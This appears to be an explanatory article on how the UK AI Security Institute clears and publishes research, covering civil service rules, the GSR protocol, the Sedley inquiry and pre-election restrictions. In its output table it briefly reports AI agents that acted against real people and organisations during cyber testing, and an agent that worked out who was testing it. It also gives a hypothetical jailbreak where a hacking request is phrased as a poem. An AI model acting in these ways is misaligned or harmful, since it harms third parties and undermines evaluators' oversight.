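# How government AI safety institutes publish research and release open-source tools

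## What government AI institutes publish, and for whom they work

A government AI safety institute is a public body whose staff test advanced AI models, study their risks and report the findings to ministers and officials. Britain founded the first one in November 2023. A year later the AI Safety Institute, as the British body was then called, counted ten equivalents in an international network. The institutes publish much of their work as papers, test results and software that anyone can download, but some of it is never made public.

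The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), it claims to be the largest government team in the world doing AI safety and security research. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose Secretary of State answers to Parliament for it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was originally called the US AI Safety Institute.

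### A research group inside a department

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became its chair, recalled that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Eleven months later the institute had more than thirty. By 2026 it had over a hundred technical staff and £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. That October the government promised another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

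The institute's founding document is DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State, presented to Parliament that November, when the taskforce became a permanent institution. She gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public, who otherwise share little of it.

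An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. AISI runs several kinds. In an automated benchmark, software puts hundreds of questions to a model and scores the answers. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat try to get dangerous output from the model. The most laborious kind is the human uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial. People such as novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with a model's help, and researchers measure how much the model helped. A report on any of these evaluations can contain information that many people want to read but a few might misuse.

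AISI cannot order a company to change anything. DSIT wrote in the founding paper that the institute is not a regulator, that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and that it would not designate any system as "safe". AISI's evaluations have no pass mark, and it has no power to stop a company from releasing a model, even after telling the company that the model is worryingly good at hacking.

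Developers also provide access to their models voluntarily. This matters most for pre-deployment evaluations, which take place before a model's public release, when only the developer has it. The leading companies had pledged early access to the taskforce, and DSIT said in 2023 that it would seek the same for the new institute. In its first year AISI evaluated 16 models, and it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the developers that had worked with it. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access has a reason to care how they will feel about its published results, even if no one raises the matter.

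In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would define its role. The institute called this a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work, which suggests that it did not think it had enough of either. Two years later the institute, now the AI Security Institute, is still a research organisation within DSIT, according to its website. Its home page uses the word "directorate", the usual Whitehall term for a division of a department.

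The institute's name changed on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, by then Secretary of State, announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Safety" would become "Security". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that oversees his department. He wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A university laboratory would probably have chosen its own name, but the institute is part of a government department, so a minister announced the change and accounted for it to Parliament. The press release (DSIT, 2025) gave the department's press office as the contact for journalists.

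### What AISI puts out

The AI Security Institute lists its output on its website, under *Blog*. As of late October 2026, the oldest entry was a progress report from February 2024. Apart from announcements about grants and partnerships, most entries are one of six kinds of publication.

| Kind of output | Example | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Test results for one named model, with marked gains on simulated multi-step attacks |
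| Research paper | A study of how conversational AI persuades people, in the journal *Science*, December 2025 | Large-scale experiments that bear on AI models in general |
| Blog post | What an AI agent could learn from inside a sealed test environment, April 2026 | A short account of an experiment: the agent worked out which organisation was testing it |
| Trends report | *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | Two years of evaluations, drawn together for a general reader |
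| Software | Inspect, open to all since spring 2024 | Code that other people can run and alter |
| Incident report | Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing, 2026 | AISI's own disclosure that AI agents in its tests had acted against real people and organisations |

Inspect, the only software in the table, is a framework for building and running language model evaluations, and AISI uses it for its own tests. The same list includes the American institute, CAISI, as a partner. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

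We separate these categories because each kind of output affects different people outside the research team, though the categories are loose: most papers arrive with a blog post that summarises them, and an evaluation report is often itself a blog post. An evaluation report is about a product that a company wants to sell. The persuasion study has no single company as its subject, but AISI has also published work on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and a government department that publishes on voters has to think about politics. People who download software will go on using it long after its developers have stopped working on it, and for purposes the developers did not choose. The incident report reflected badly on the same institution that had to decide whether to publish it.

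### Two ways of working

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI, publish early and under their own names. They usually post preprints, which are papers put online before any journal has reviewed them, and often release the code so that other people can rerun the experiment and find mistakes. They publish early because a finding about one model becomes outdated when the next model comes out, and they use their names because hiring in the field depends heavily on a person's public work. Company laboratories may review papers before release, but university researchers don't need their superiors to agree with their conclusions.

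Most people who do AISI's research are British civil servants, who work under different rules. *The Civil Service code* rests on a 2010 Act and forms part of each official's contract. Under it, civil servants are accountable to ministers, who are accountable to Parliament. They need ministerial authorisation for any contact with the media, and they must not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. They must also serve governments of any party equally well, and keep the confidence of people who might be ministers after the next election.

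There is a reason for this, even if it looks stifling from a laboratory. If an official argues in public for a law, the minister has to adopt the position or disown it, and the opposition learns which side the official is on. Officials therefore give advice in private and the minister takes the public position, so Parliament knows whom to hold responsible. The same applies when officials appear before Parliament. According to the UK government's guidance for such appearances, the *Osmotherly Rules* (2014), an official who answers a select committee's questions speaks for the minister and follows the minister's instructions.

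Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular model will explain how to break into a hospital's computers if the user phrases the request as a poem. At a university, she could publish the finding within days and tell a reporter that the government ought to step in. At AISI, the same finding is official information, so she needs authority to release it and separate clearance to speak to the reporter. She should probably not comment on what the government ought to do, because that is the minister's role.

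Openness is part of the civil servant's culture as well as the researcher's. The Code also obliges officials to set out facts truthfully, to correct errors as soon as possible and to handle information "as openly as possible within the legal framework". They must not ignore inconvenient facts when they give advice. A scientist would accept all these duties, but the two traditions differ over who decides when a result is ready to publish. In research the author decides, whereas in the civil service the decision belongs to somebody accountable to Parliament or to that person's delegate.

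The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits people from open research into government service, and its job adverts reflect both. *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, an open call for security experts and engineers, lists benefits including "Opportunities to publish and collaborate externally" and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". It also mentions background checks, a preference for people eligible for counter-terrorism clearance, and the Civil Service Code. At the top grade, a researcher earns £145,000, made up of a £76,475 base salary and a £68,525 "technical allowance".

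In 2024, Hogarth described the aim as a "startup inside the government" and argued that government could keep pace with AI only if it could "ship fast and iterate". He acknowledged "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" but left readers to speculate about what they were. Iterating in public is harder for a government department than for a startup, which can more easily tolerate public mistakes. If a department made a mistaken claim about a company's model, the government would be responsible and the minister would have to answer for it.

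### "Available to the world"

The founding paper of 2023 makes two different commitments on openness. In the introduction, DSIT said that the institute would "make its work available to the world" so that countries everywhere could respond to advanced AI. In the later passage on information exchange, DSIT wrote that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. The condition is stricter for test results that go to other countries, which must be shared "safely, securely and appropriately". Where the paper deals with companies' models, the research team is to share results "as appropriate".

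DSIT did not explain how "work" differs from "findings", and the definitions at the end of its paper do not cover "appropriate". Perhaps "work" means research and tools, which go to everybody, and "findings" means the results of tests on particular models, which go to whoever needs them. That reading would reconcile the two. It would also be a sensible policy, and it is close to what has happened in practice.

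Later statements are closer to the narrower wording. In its first-year review, the institute said it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. In its 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute said it could not publish the full scope of even its methods and research objectives. The agenda lists three ways the research is meant to have an effect: AISI briefs decision-makers in the British government and its allies, turns findings into standards and protocols with other governments, and works with AI companies to make their models safer. All three can succeed without a published paper, although publication clearly helps with standards and protocols.

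This means the institute works first for ministers, and for the wider world through them or with their permission. It doesn't settle who decides what is appropriate to share from a given result, or on what grounds.

The decision to publish is occasionally made in public. In November 2026, AISI's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the growing risks from AI. Such advice normally stays private, but Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), asked AISI to publish it that afternoon. AISI published it the same day under the title *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially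 more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

In that case the Prime Minister decided, probably because he was about to base an international proposal on the letter. Few publications get that kind of attention. Readers of an ordinary evaluation report see the result but not the decision behind it, though ministers, the security agencies and the company that lent the model may all have had an interest in what the report would contain.

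## How a publication is cleared inside a UK department

AISI does not appear to have published its own sign-off procedure, and first-hand accounts by its staff are hard to find. But the general rules for research in government departments are public, and they give a fair idea of who has a say before a paper is published. They do not show how long any particular AISI paper waited for sign-off, or who was reviewing it.

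It is not certain which department clears the AI Security Institute's publications. The institute's own website places it in DSIT, but in June 2026 its page on GOV.UK, the government's main website, placed it in the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. The same rules apply in both departments, but a different minister and different senior scientists would apply them.

### From the research plan to the press office

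If an AISI researcher wants to study whether a chatbot can talk people out of vaccination, the Civil Service Code's ban on unauthorised disclosure applies to her even before she recruits volunteers. The Civil Service Management Code, which covers the terms on which departments employ staff, also requires her to get clearance before she publishes or says anything in public that draws on her official work. Neither code sets a deadline, so a department could comply with both and still delay her paper for years.

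Government Social Research (GSR), the profession for the government's social researchers, sets much more detailed rules. Its *Publishing research and analysis in government* (2015), better known as the GSR Publication Protocol, contains a model timetable and five principles: departments should make their research public, release it promptly, release it in a way that promotes public trust, plan how to communicate it, and make clear who is responsible for the release. A new edition replaced this one in December 2021. GSR's summary shows that the five principles are the same, but some of the 2015 details that follow may have changed.

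Clearance begins before the research, when the department decides whether the protocol covers the study and the researcher tells ministers that she intends to publish. The department then announces the project, with its aim and timescale. Since the 2021 revision, departments also have to publish research protocols and analysis plans in advance, according to the Government Office for Science's *Improving the transparency of scientific evidence* (2022). This probably helps openness more than it seems to, because it is harder to withhold a result when outsiders know that one is due.

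The draft then goes to scientific peer reviewers, who normally have up to a month to read it. The authors have up to another month to revise it. The reviewers check quality, and a department may decline to publish poor work, but the public can still request it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the researcher submits the paper to an academic journal, the journal sets the timetable.

For senior sign-off, the permanent secretary, who is the department's top civil servant, appoints a named person with the "authority and expertise" to judge whether the protocol covers an output. That person, normally the department's head of profession for social research, is responsible for the release and for making sure colleagues follow the protocol. In uncertain cases, they can ask the director of analysis or the chief scientific adviser.

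Researchers should consult the press office as early as possible. Under the 2015 protocol, the research lead signs off any press release about the findings, and the analytical lead clears any policy press release that refers to them. Press officers must also follow the propriety guidance of the Government Communication Service, their professional body, which requires publicity to be objective, explanatory and not party political. Standards from the Office for Statistics Regulation (2025), the statistics watchdog, call for clarity and accuracy when public bodies cite research in press releases, blogs, social media posts and speeches. These standards presumably apply to AISI's blog posts.

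The findings are confidential until release. Accredited journalists may see a complex report early under embargo, usually no more than 48 hours before publication. Even hinting to an outsider that the results are "favourable" or "unfavourable" to government policy counts as a wrongful release, and the department may respond by publishing the full report as soon as it can.

The 2015 protocol gave no role to special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, but in practice they may have a large one. The best evidence is in *Missing Evidence* (2016), the report of Sir Stephen Sedley's inquiry into delayed government research. Fiona Fox, chief executive of the Science Media Centre, told Sedley, a retired Court of Appeal judge, that no report could come out without a slot on the Grid, the system that special advisers in Number 10 used to manage each week's government announcements.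 She had heard that one report on animal research was delayed because it clashed with the Prime Minister's "Alzheimer's Week". She had also heard that a 200-page report on mental health was delayed because two of its pages linked recession with depression and the government had a major speech on the economy coming up. Her account is ten years old and partly second-hand, but if it is right, political staff could delay a paper that every scientist in the department had approved.

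### Whether a minister can stop it

On paper, the 2015 protocol gave ministers only advance notice. They were to be "informed" of the intention to publish, see the schedule of coming releases, and hear about emerging findings. The model timetable included no step for ministerial approval. The third principle required that there be "no opportunity – or perception of opportunity" for anyone to alter, withhold or delay findings for political reasons.

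The minister had some control over timing. The department was normally expected to publish within 12 weeks of agreement on the final output, but it could choose a date in that period that suited a policy announcement. If it missed the deadline, it had to notify the relevant head of profession and record the reason. Practical or legal reasons, such as an election or an approaching Budget, were acceptable.

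In 2022 a member of parliament asked the Treasury what happens to a department that breaches the protocol. John Glen replied by quoting the protocol's new edition in the written answer *Government: Research* (2022). Heads of profession monitor the 12-week period and report to the GSR Board. Persistent problems, or long delays to individual reports, go up to the directors of analysis and another board. GSR also works with the Office for Statistics Regulation. Glen mentioned no penalty, though this oversight may well embarrass a department.

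The 12-week deadline also has a weakness, because it runs from the agreed final draft. The 2015 glossary defined in-house research as work "that has been agreed with policy colleagues and/or Ministers", and most of AISI's research is in-house. On that wording, a department can keep asking for changes without missing the deadline, because the 12 weeks don't start until the draft is agreed.

A minister can also refuse to publish. The Department for Work and Pensions commissioned a report from NatCen, a research institute, on how people use health and disability benefits, then decided not to publish it. When a peer asked whether this was consistent with the protocol, the minister replied that the protocol "provides guidance" and that ministers must consider publication case by case, in the best interests of policy formation. The minister relied on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for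 policy still in development, which protects the ability of ministers and their advisers to discuss policy in private.

The protocol contains no ministerial veto, but ministers still have one because the protocol can't override the Civil Service Code. A researcher who published against her minister's wishes would breach the Code, however good her paper was.

Official statistics follow different rules. DSIT's chief statistician draws up the release arrangements, and the department confirms each date at least four weeks ahead and publicly explains any later change. The regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, says in its *OSR statement on data transparency and the role of Heads of Profession* that decisions to release statistics and data should be "free from political interference". These rules rest on a statutory code. Ministers would find it hard to move an unemployment figure away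 from an awkward week, but the protocol expressly let them time an AISI study to suit an announcement.

### Which of AISI's work the rules cover

The 2015 protocol defined research as systematic data collection by scientific methods, designed to produce robust information "on an issue, policy or group of the population". The phrase "an issue" is broad, but the protocol is for social research, which Government Social Research's *GSR Ethical Assurance for Social and Behavioural Research* describes as the study of people, groups, organisations and society, including their attitudes and behaviour.

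The vaccination study clearly qualifies. A test in which a model tries to break into a simulated computer network probably doesn't, since it has no human subjects. Human uplift studies are harder to classify, because they have human participants but are meant to find out how dangerous the model is. The named person in the department would have to make the decision, and could reasonably decide either way.

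The GSR protocol sets no publication deadline for AISI's hacking tests, but government guidance on research integrity sets a soft one. The guidance is based on the Concordat to Support Research Integrity, a voluntary national statement of good research practice written mainly for universities. The government's chief scientists and heads of analysis have signed up to its principles. The *Guidance to implement the Concordat to Support Research Integrity within government*, last updated in January 2026, defines research much more widely than the protocol does, as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared". It says departments that conduct or commission such research should follow the protocol's principles and publish at the earliest appropriate point, and it repeats the normal maximum of 12 weeks. It names damage to reputation as the main risk for a department that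 ignores it.

The guidance's reasons for not publishing include national security, commercial confidentiality, criminal proceedings, limits on data-sharing and the legal protection of confidential advice to ministers. Various laws also take priority over openness, including the Official Secrets Act and the 2010 Act on which the Civil Service Code is based. Security and commercial confidentiality are the obvious reasons for an institute that tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, although under the guidance commercial objections may lapse with time.

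A department that holds research back should document its reasons and keep an audit trail. It should also look for the widest audience that can safely see the work, trying relevant academics first, then specialist groups, then colleagues elsewhere in government. Each year it should publish a statement that includes what it did not publish and why.

These annual statements ought to be the best place to find out how much AISI research stays private. *Implementing the Concordat to Support Research Integrity within government* lists them, but when last updated, on 30 September 2025, it included no DSIT statement for any year and no DSIT official among those overseeing research integrity. DSIT may have published a statement elsewhere. The Cabinet Office produced one for 2024–25, so if AISI has moved there, its unpublished work could in principle appear in a later statement.

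The exemption for briefings is probably a bigger loophole than the distinction between social and technical research. Both the 2015 protocol and the integrity guidance exclude briefing for ministers that draws on research to meet a specific need for information, and AISI exists partly to brief ministers. A test of whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen would count as research if it were planned as a study. If officials ask for the same test because a minister wants the answer by Friday, the result is arguably a briefing, and neither document requires anyone to publish it.

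The protocol also binds departments but only encourages agencies and other arm's-length bodies to comply, unless they are members of GSR themselves. If the government's 2024 plan to give the institute a statutory footing had made AISI a separate public body, it would have been more independent of ministers but less bound by the 12-week rule.

### The Sedley inquiry

Sedley's inquiry is the fullest outside check on whether departments follow such rules, although it predates AISI by seven years. Sense about Science, a charity that campaigns for the public use of evidence, launched it in September 2015. Sedley, a trustee of the charity, and two of its staff took written evidence and interviewed researchers, politicians and officials. They also sent Freedom of Information requests to 24 ministerial departments and two agencies, asking what research each had commissioned between July 2013 and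 July 2015 and what had happened to it.

Most departments could not answer, though four of the 24 and both agencies supplied full lists. Ten said that finding out would take too much time and money. The Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which runs about 1,000 studies a year, estimated that it might need 160 working days. Sedley called the result "ghost research", meaning unpublished studies that nobody in the department knows about once the officials who commissioned them have moved on.

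Without complete records, he could not measure how common delays were, so he examined nine cases, most of which had become known through the press.

| Research | What happened | Reason given or found |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum price for alcohol | Released in July 2013, on the day the government rejected the policy | The researchers had agreed to wait for the government's response |
| Ways to cut sugar consumption | Withheld from a Commons committee, then released in October 2015 | It was informing future policy |
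| Horsemeat in the food supply | Final report delayed until September 2014 | Partly a change of ministers, partly fear of the public's reaction |
| Immigration and unemployment | Released two days after the BBC reported its suppression | Downing Street sources called it unfinished |
| Drug laws in 13 countries | Released in October 2014; a minister said it had been ready since July | Sedley found only political ones |
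| Food banks | Released eight months after a steering committee approved it | Quality review |
| Choosing a distant family doctor | Released in the same week as a contract that adopted the scheme | Peer review |
| Minimum age for marriage visas | Never published by the Home Office; it came out independently | Doubts about quality |
| Fracking and house prices | Released with large sections blacked out, then in full on the Information Commissioner's order | Officials needed room for early thinking |

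Sedley found "no recent evidence of the indefinite suppression of research", but good evidence of delay, which he thought could do as much harm. In July 2013, for example, a welfare minister argued that more people were using food banks because there were more food banks. The unpublished food bank study linked their use to immediate financial crisis, often after changes to benefits. Nobody outside government could compare its findings with his claim until the following February. In the marriage visa case, the home secretary raised the minimum age to 21 after receiving researchers' advice against it. In 2011 the Supreme Court held the change invalid because the government lacked robust evidence that it would deter forced marriages.

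Quality control is the reason that needs the most careful scrutiny, because it is sometimes true. The food bank researchers said that the first peer review was positive and that later objections concerned the effect on policy. In the marriage visa case, though, two external reviewers criticised the draft for sampling bias and other problems, and the researchers revised it. Sedley argued that a department with doubts should get an independent assessment quickly and, if the work is poor, publish it with a critique.

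Sedley's inquiry covered research that departments commission from outsiders. He deliberately excluded in-house research because he thought there was too much of it and it was too mixed up with confidential advice to ministers. This limits how far AISI's critics can rely on his findings. Dame Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, told him that a department could fairly time the publication of civil servants' own research to fall within weeks of a policy announcement, but that outside researchers should largely set their own dates. Still, two of his nine cases, on immigration and on fracking, were about officials' own analysis, and he considered much of his reasoning relevant to internal research.

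He made six recommendations:

- a public central register of all externally commissioned research, with expected publication dates
- guidance on how to separate research from advice
- a commitment to prompt publication in every research contract
- publication of the evidence behind each policy, with reasons where the government rejects it
- a clear statement of the existing rules, and adherence to them
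- training for ministers, special advisers and communications staff

The third dates back to at least the 1980s, when British academics were fighting a health department contract that made publication subject to the secretary of state's consent, which "shall not be unreasonably withheld", as Phillips reported in *U.K. Policy Researchers Fear Ministry Censors*. Some thirty years later, Sedley's witnesses told him that almost the same wording was the usual form.

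Some of what Sedley wanted has since happened, though it is hard to know how much his report contributed. The revised protocol and the integrity guidance both appeared within six years, and the guidance lists his inquiry among its useful sources. The closest equivalent to his proposed register is the Evaluation Registry, which covers studies of whether government policies worked, not tests of AI models. Under the Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* (2024), a department that keeps failing to register its studies can be reported to the statistics regulator and to the Treasury teams that oversee its spending, which is a stronger threat than anything Glen described. The registry is still narrower than Sedley's proposal, and it is unclear whether it would include a study of a chatbot.

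### Arguments for and against clearance

The constitutional case for clearance rests on the minister's accountability to Parliament, but witnesses to the inquiry added practical reasons. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the Commons science committee, argued that where safety is at stake, publishing findings critical of government policy without saying what the government is doing about the problem could damage public confidence. If AISI reported that a widely used model could help attackers shut down a power station, for example, journalists would first ask what ministers planned to do, and it would be better to have an answer. The alcohol researchers said that if they had published just before the government's decision, readers might have mistaken their paper for the announcement.

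Accuracy is another argument for clearance, and a strong one for an institute that reports on companies' products. It justifies scientific review and letting the company check facts, but it gives special advisers no reason to choose the week of publication. Sedley accepted that departments need a short time to read a report and prepare a response, but he did not accept a conflict with policy as a reason for delay. In that case, he wrote, the government should publish its reasons for disagreeing and have the argument in public.

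His best examples are of awkward research that came out on time. One study examined how prepared organisations were for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism. Some worried that even its questions would reveal weaknesses in national security, and AISI faces the same kind of problem. Researchers and officials met beforehand to settle the questions, the methods and how to explain the results, and the study came out promptly and in full. A review of biofuels that could have embarrassed the government took under six months from commission to publication.

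Researchers who had been through a clearance delay also told the inquiry that they were less willing to work for the government again. AISI recruits partly on the chance to publish, so it has more to lose from this than most parts of Whitehall. The developer may well have replaced the model in the study by the time a paper is cleared, since two months of peer review and revision followed by 12 weeks of waiting comes to nearly five months.

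Jonathan Portes, a former chief economist at the Cabinet Office, raised the most serious objection to stricter rules. He told Sedley that if ministers know they can't delay or soften research, most of them will commission much less of it. He wanted major departments to have independent evaluation offices with protected budgets and direct access to Commons committees. Sedley replied that departments with public registers were still commissioning plenty of research, but this is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a register records research but doesn't stop a minister from holding it back. Democratic Audit's *Government buries its own research* (2016) argued that Sedley's remedies would not fix poor commissioning unless the public and researchers had a say in which questions the government asks. AISI has some protection because it chooses many of its own questions. But ministers decide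 its budget and remit, so a minister who disliked its findings could ask for less of that research without blocking any papers.

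## Publishing in the weeks before an election

An election can delay a paper even after everyone in the department has approved it. For several weeks before a vote, British civil servants limit announcements, publicity and public appearances. This is officially called the pre-election period, though many people still call it purdah. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024, the restrictions began at 00:01 on Saturday 25 May. Researchers with a finished paper had two working days to publish it. After that, they would probably have to wait until the vote on 4 July, and perhaps much longer.

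### What the restrictions are for

The Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) contains the rules for that election and covers all UK civil servants and the staff of arm's-length public bodies. Civil servants must be impartial and look impartial, nobody may use public resources to help a party, and departments should not compete with the candidates for the public's attention.

The last of these is the one that restricts research, because a report can be accurate and fair and still dominate the news for a day. The Cabinet Office warned that even material produced with "complete impartiality" may attract criticism during a campaign, so a paper's neutrality doesn't exempt it.

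Suppose AISI had reported in mid-June 2024 that popular chatbots could help criminals break into company networks, while one party was promising a law on AI and another was opposing it. Even if the report mentioned neither party, a candidate would quote it the next morning, and the other side would ask why a government department had released it that week. The same officials would then have to work for whichever party won.

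The restrictions apply mainly to publicity, and most of the institute's other work can continue. Ministers remain in charge of their departments and still receive the briefings they need on urgent problems. International business continues as normal, so AISI could have kept testing models with its American counterpart. If a test had found something alarming, the guidance would not have stopped AISI from telling the company. In an emergency, departments can also use their websites and social media to inform the public.

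The people who decide what to publish also change. Most special advisers had to leave their posts by 30 May 2024, presumably including most of those who managed the Grid of government announcements. Hard cases went to the department's director or head of communications, then to the permanent secretary, and if necessary to the Cabinet Office's Propriety and Ethics Team. The publishing guidance in *General elections* leaves decisions about material on GOV.UK to each organisation. Officials therefore had more say than usual over what was published for about six weeks, although they had been told to be cautious.

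### What the 2024 rules allowed

The guidance does not mention AI, preprints or open-source software. An AISI official would have had to work out how to apply it from three sections that the Cabinet Office wrote with press offices and statisticians in mind.

Under Section I, on communications, departments could go on issuing routine factual press notices, such as regular statistics. They could normally issue routine factual publications too, such as health and safety advice, but they had to consult the head of communications on each publication, who had to consider its subject and likely readers. The Cabinet Office asked for "a similar approach" to blogs and social media, but departments could not update blogs that comment on government policies or proposals. Press releases to members of parliament stopped.

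A blog post about a new model's hacking ability is hard to classify under these rules. It is factual and need not comment on policy, but it is hardly routine, and newspapers might well report on it.

Older material could stay online. Officials could correct it and refer to it when answering questions, but they could not draw further attention to it. AISI had published its first technical blog post, with test results for several leading models, on 20 May. The post could stay on the website through the campaign, but staff were not supposed to promote it on social media in June. Website maintenance and planned technical development could also continue, provided they did not involve a publicity campaign.

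Section K covers statistics, but the Cabinet Office extended the section's principles to "social research and other government analytical services". This category is wider than the one in the GSR Publication Protocol, which probably excludes tests without human subjects. A test of whether a model can break into a simulated network might count as the work of an analytical service, though the guidance does not define the phrase.

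Under Section K, regular statistical releases went ahead if the department had already announced them. Ad hoc releases needed exceptional circumstances and the approval of the National Statistician, who heads the government's statistical service. If a department had promised a release in June without naming the day, the release had to wait until after the election, and the same applied to social research.

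The guidance probably requires a precise day because a department that announced in April that it would publish on 6 June can't be accused of choosing that date to help or hurt a candidate. Naming a day might not have allowed a one-off study to go ahead, because the guidance protects "regular" releases and a single study may still be ad hoc. The AI Security Institute's list of blog posts includes no calendar of coming research, and AISI would find it difficult to keep one because it often can't know months ahead when a company will release the model it wants to write about.

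The section also affects research that has not started. Officials were to postpone or abandon ad hoc surveys and other research that might cause controversy or relate to an election issue. A new survey of how voters use chatbots to learn about politics would very likely fall under this rule, even if the researchers planned to publish it a year later. Staff had to limit commentary on statistics to the most basic factual clarification, but they could still explain their methods to anyone who asked.

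Under Section A, officials should decline invitations to public events where they may be asked about future government policy or "matters of public controversy". A workshop on the statistics of model testing is probably safe, but a panel on whether AI needs regulation would lead to such questions.

| What an AISI researcher wants to do | Likely answer in June 2024 | Stated in the guidance, or interpretation? |
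|---|---|---|
| Publish a blog post with new test results | Wait, unless the head of communications regards it as routine and factual | Interpretation. The guidance states only that policy blogs must stop and that others need a case-by-case decision |
| Post a preprint | Wait, unless it has a precise date announced beforehand or exceptional approval | Interpretation. Section K covers social research and other analysis, but does not mention preprints or tests of AI models |
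| Speak at a conference | Go if the event is purely technical; decline if questions about policy are likely | The test is stated. Applying it to a particular conference is interpretation |
| Release a software update | Go ahead, without publicity | Interpretation, by analogy with the rule on technical development of existing websites |
| Answer a freedom of information request | Answer within the legal deadline | Stated. There is no general power to defer a decision until after the election |

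Outsiders may be able to use the freedom of information rule to obtain research before the election. The normal deadline for a reply is 20 working days, so a request received on 28 May 2024 would have been due an answer by 25 June, nine days before the poll. But the 2015 protocol from Government Social Research points to an exemption for research that a department already intends to publish. The department can refuse to release it early if that is reasonable and in the public interest, even if it has not set a publication date. So if a journalist had requested a finished AISI study in the middle of the campaign, the department might have replied promptly but refused to release the study before publication.

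At least one other public body read the restrictions strictly. The National Infrastructure Commission, which then advised ministers on transport, energy and similar matters, announced in *The pre-election period* (2024) that it could not publish "new reports, comment or analysis" until a new government had formed. It continued its other work. If AISI held back its own reports during the campaign, it was not the only expert public body to do so.

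### How an election extends the 12-week limit

If the authors, reviewers and policy colleagues on an AISI study agree the final text on 15 March 2024, the department should publish it by 7 June under the 12-week limit. The pre-election restrictions begin after ten weeks, but the department is entitled to use all twelve and has no official notice of a July election until 22 May. If by 24 May it has neither published the study nor announced a precise publication date, the study has to wait.

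The poll is on 4 July, so the earliest possible publication date after it is 5 July, 16 weeks after the text was agreed and four weeks after the original deadline. Publication would probably be later still, because under the protocol, ministers should know what their department intends to publish, and incoming ministers would have only just started.

The 16 weeks are counted from the date the final text was agreed, at least in the 2015 edition, so they leave out everything that happened before then. If peer review and revision had taken the two months that the model timetable allows, the researchers would have had their results in mid-January, nearly six months before readers would have seen them in July.

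This delay would not break the protocol, which lets a department miss the deadline because of an election if it records that reason. But the rule on prompt release sets no new deadline after the vote, so a study held until 5 July for the election could then be delayed further for a weaker reason.

### Local and devolved elections in 2026

The rules are much looser when the UK government itself is not up for election. On 7 May 2026 there were elections to the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and many English councils. The Cabinet Office's *May 2026 Elections* (2026) told officials that UK government business could continue, because the government would remain in office whatever the results.

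They still had to take care over announcements that could affect those contests, starting on 26 March for Scotland, 8 April for Wales and 16 April for the English local elections. An announcement might be sensitive because it concerned a particular place, would affect an area that was voting, or dealt with an issue the candidates were likely to argue about. A report on whether chatbots give voters wrong information about the Senedd elections would clearly be sensitive, but one on whether a model can find weaknesses in software would not be, unless perhaps the software belonged to a council.

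There was no general hold on research without a fixed publication date. The Cabinet Office told departments to follow the usual Government Social Research code and publication protocol for social research, so the 12-week limit presumably still applied.

Under the 2026 guidance, ministers considering postponing an announcement must also weigh the risk that the delay itself could influence the election result. The 2024 rules on research have no such requirement, though delaying research surely carries the same risk. If AISI finds during a campaign that a government policy on AI isn't working, publishing could hurt the governing party and waiting could help it. In 2024 the Cabinet Office dealt with this by relying on dates announced in advance, which works well for monthly statistics but less well for a study with no fixed completion date.

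### What AISI published in 2024 and 2026

The AI Security Institute's blog has a three-month gap around the 2024 election. Two entries, a progress report and the technical post about the institute's tests, are dated 20 May 2024. The next entry, on its plans for safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe), is dated 23 August.

Meanwhile, its programmers kept releasing software. AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the official record of changes to Inspect, lists eight versions between 29 May and 25 June. The same eight appear on the page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) in a package index, a catalogue from which programmers install software. The index dates one of them 16 June, while the changelog dates it 15 June. The next version came out on 14 July.

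Some of these updates fixed small faults, such as a log viewer that did not refresh reliably, while others added substantial features. The mid-June version let users run a model's code in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, and included an example based on hacking puzzles. AISI had made Inspect public only that April and was still developing it rapidly. It released eight versions in the 24 days up to 14 May, and updates continued at a somewhat slower pace during the campaign.

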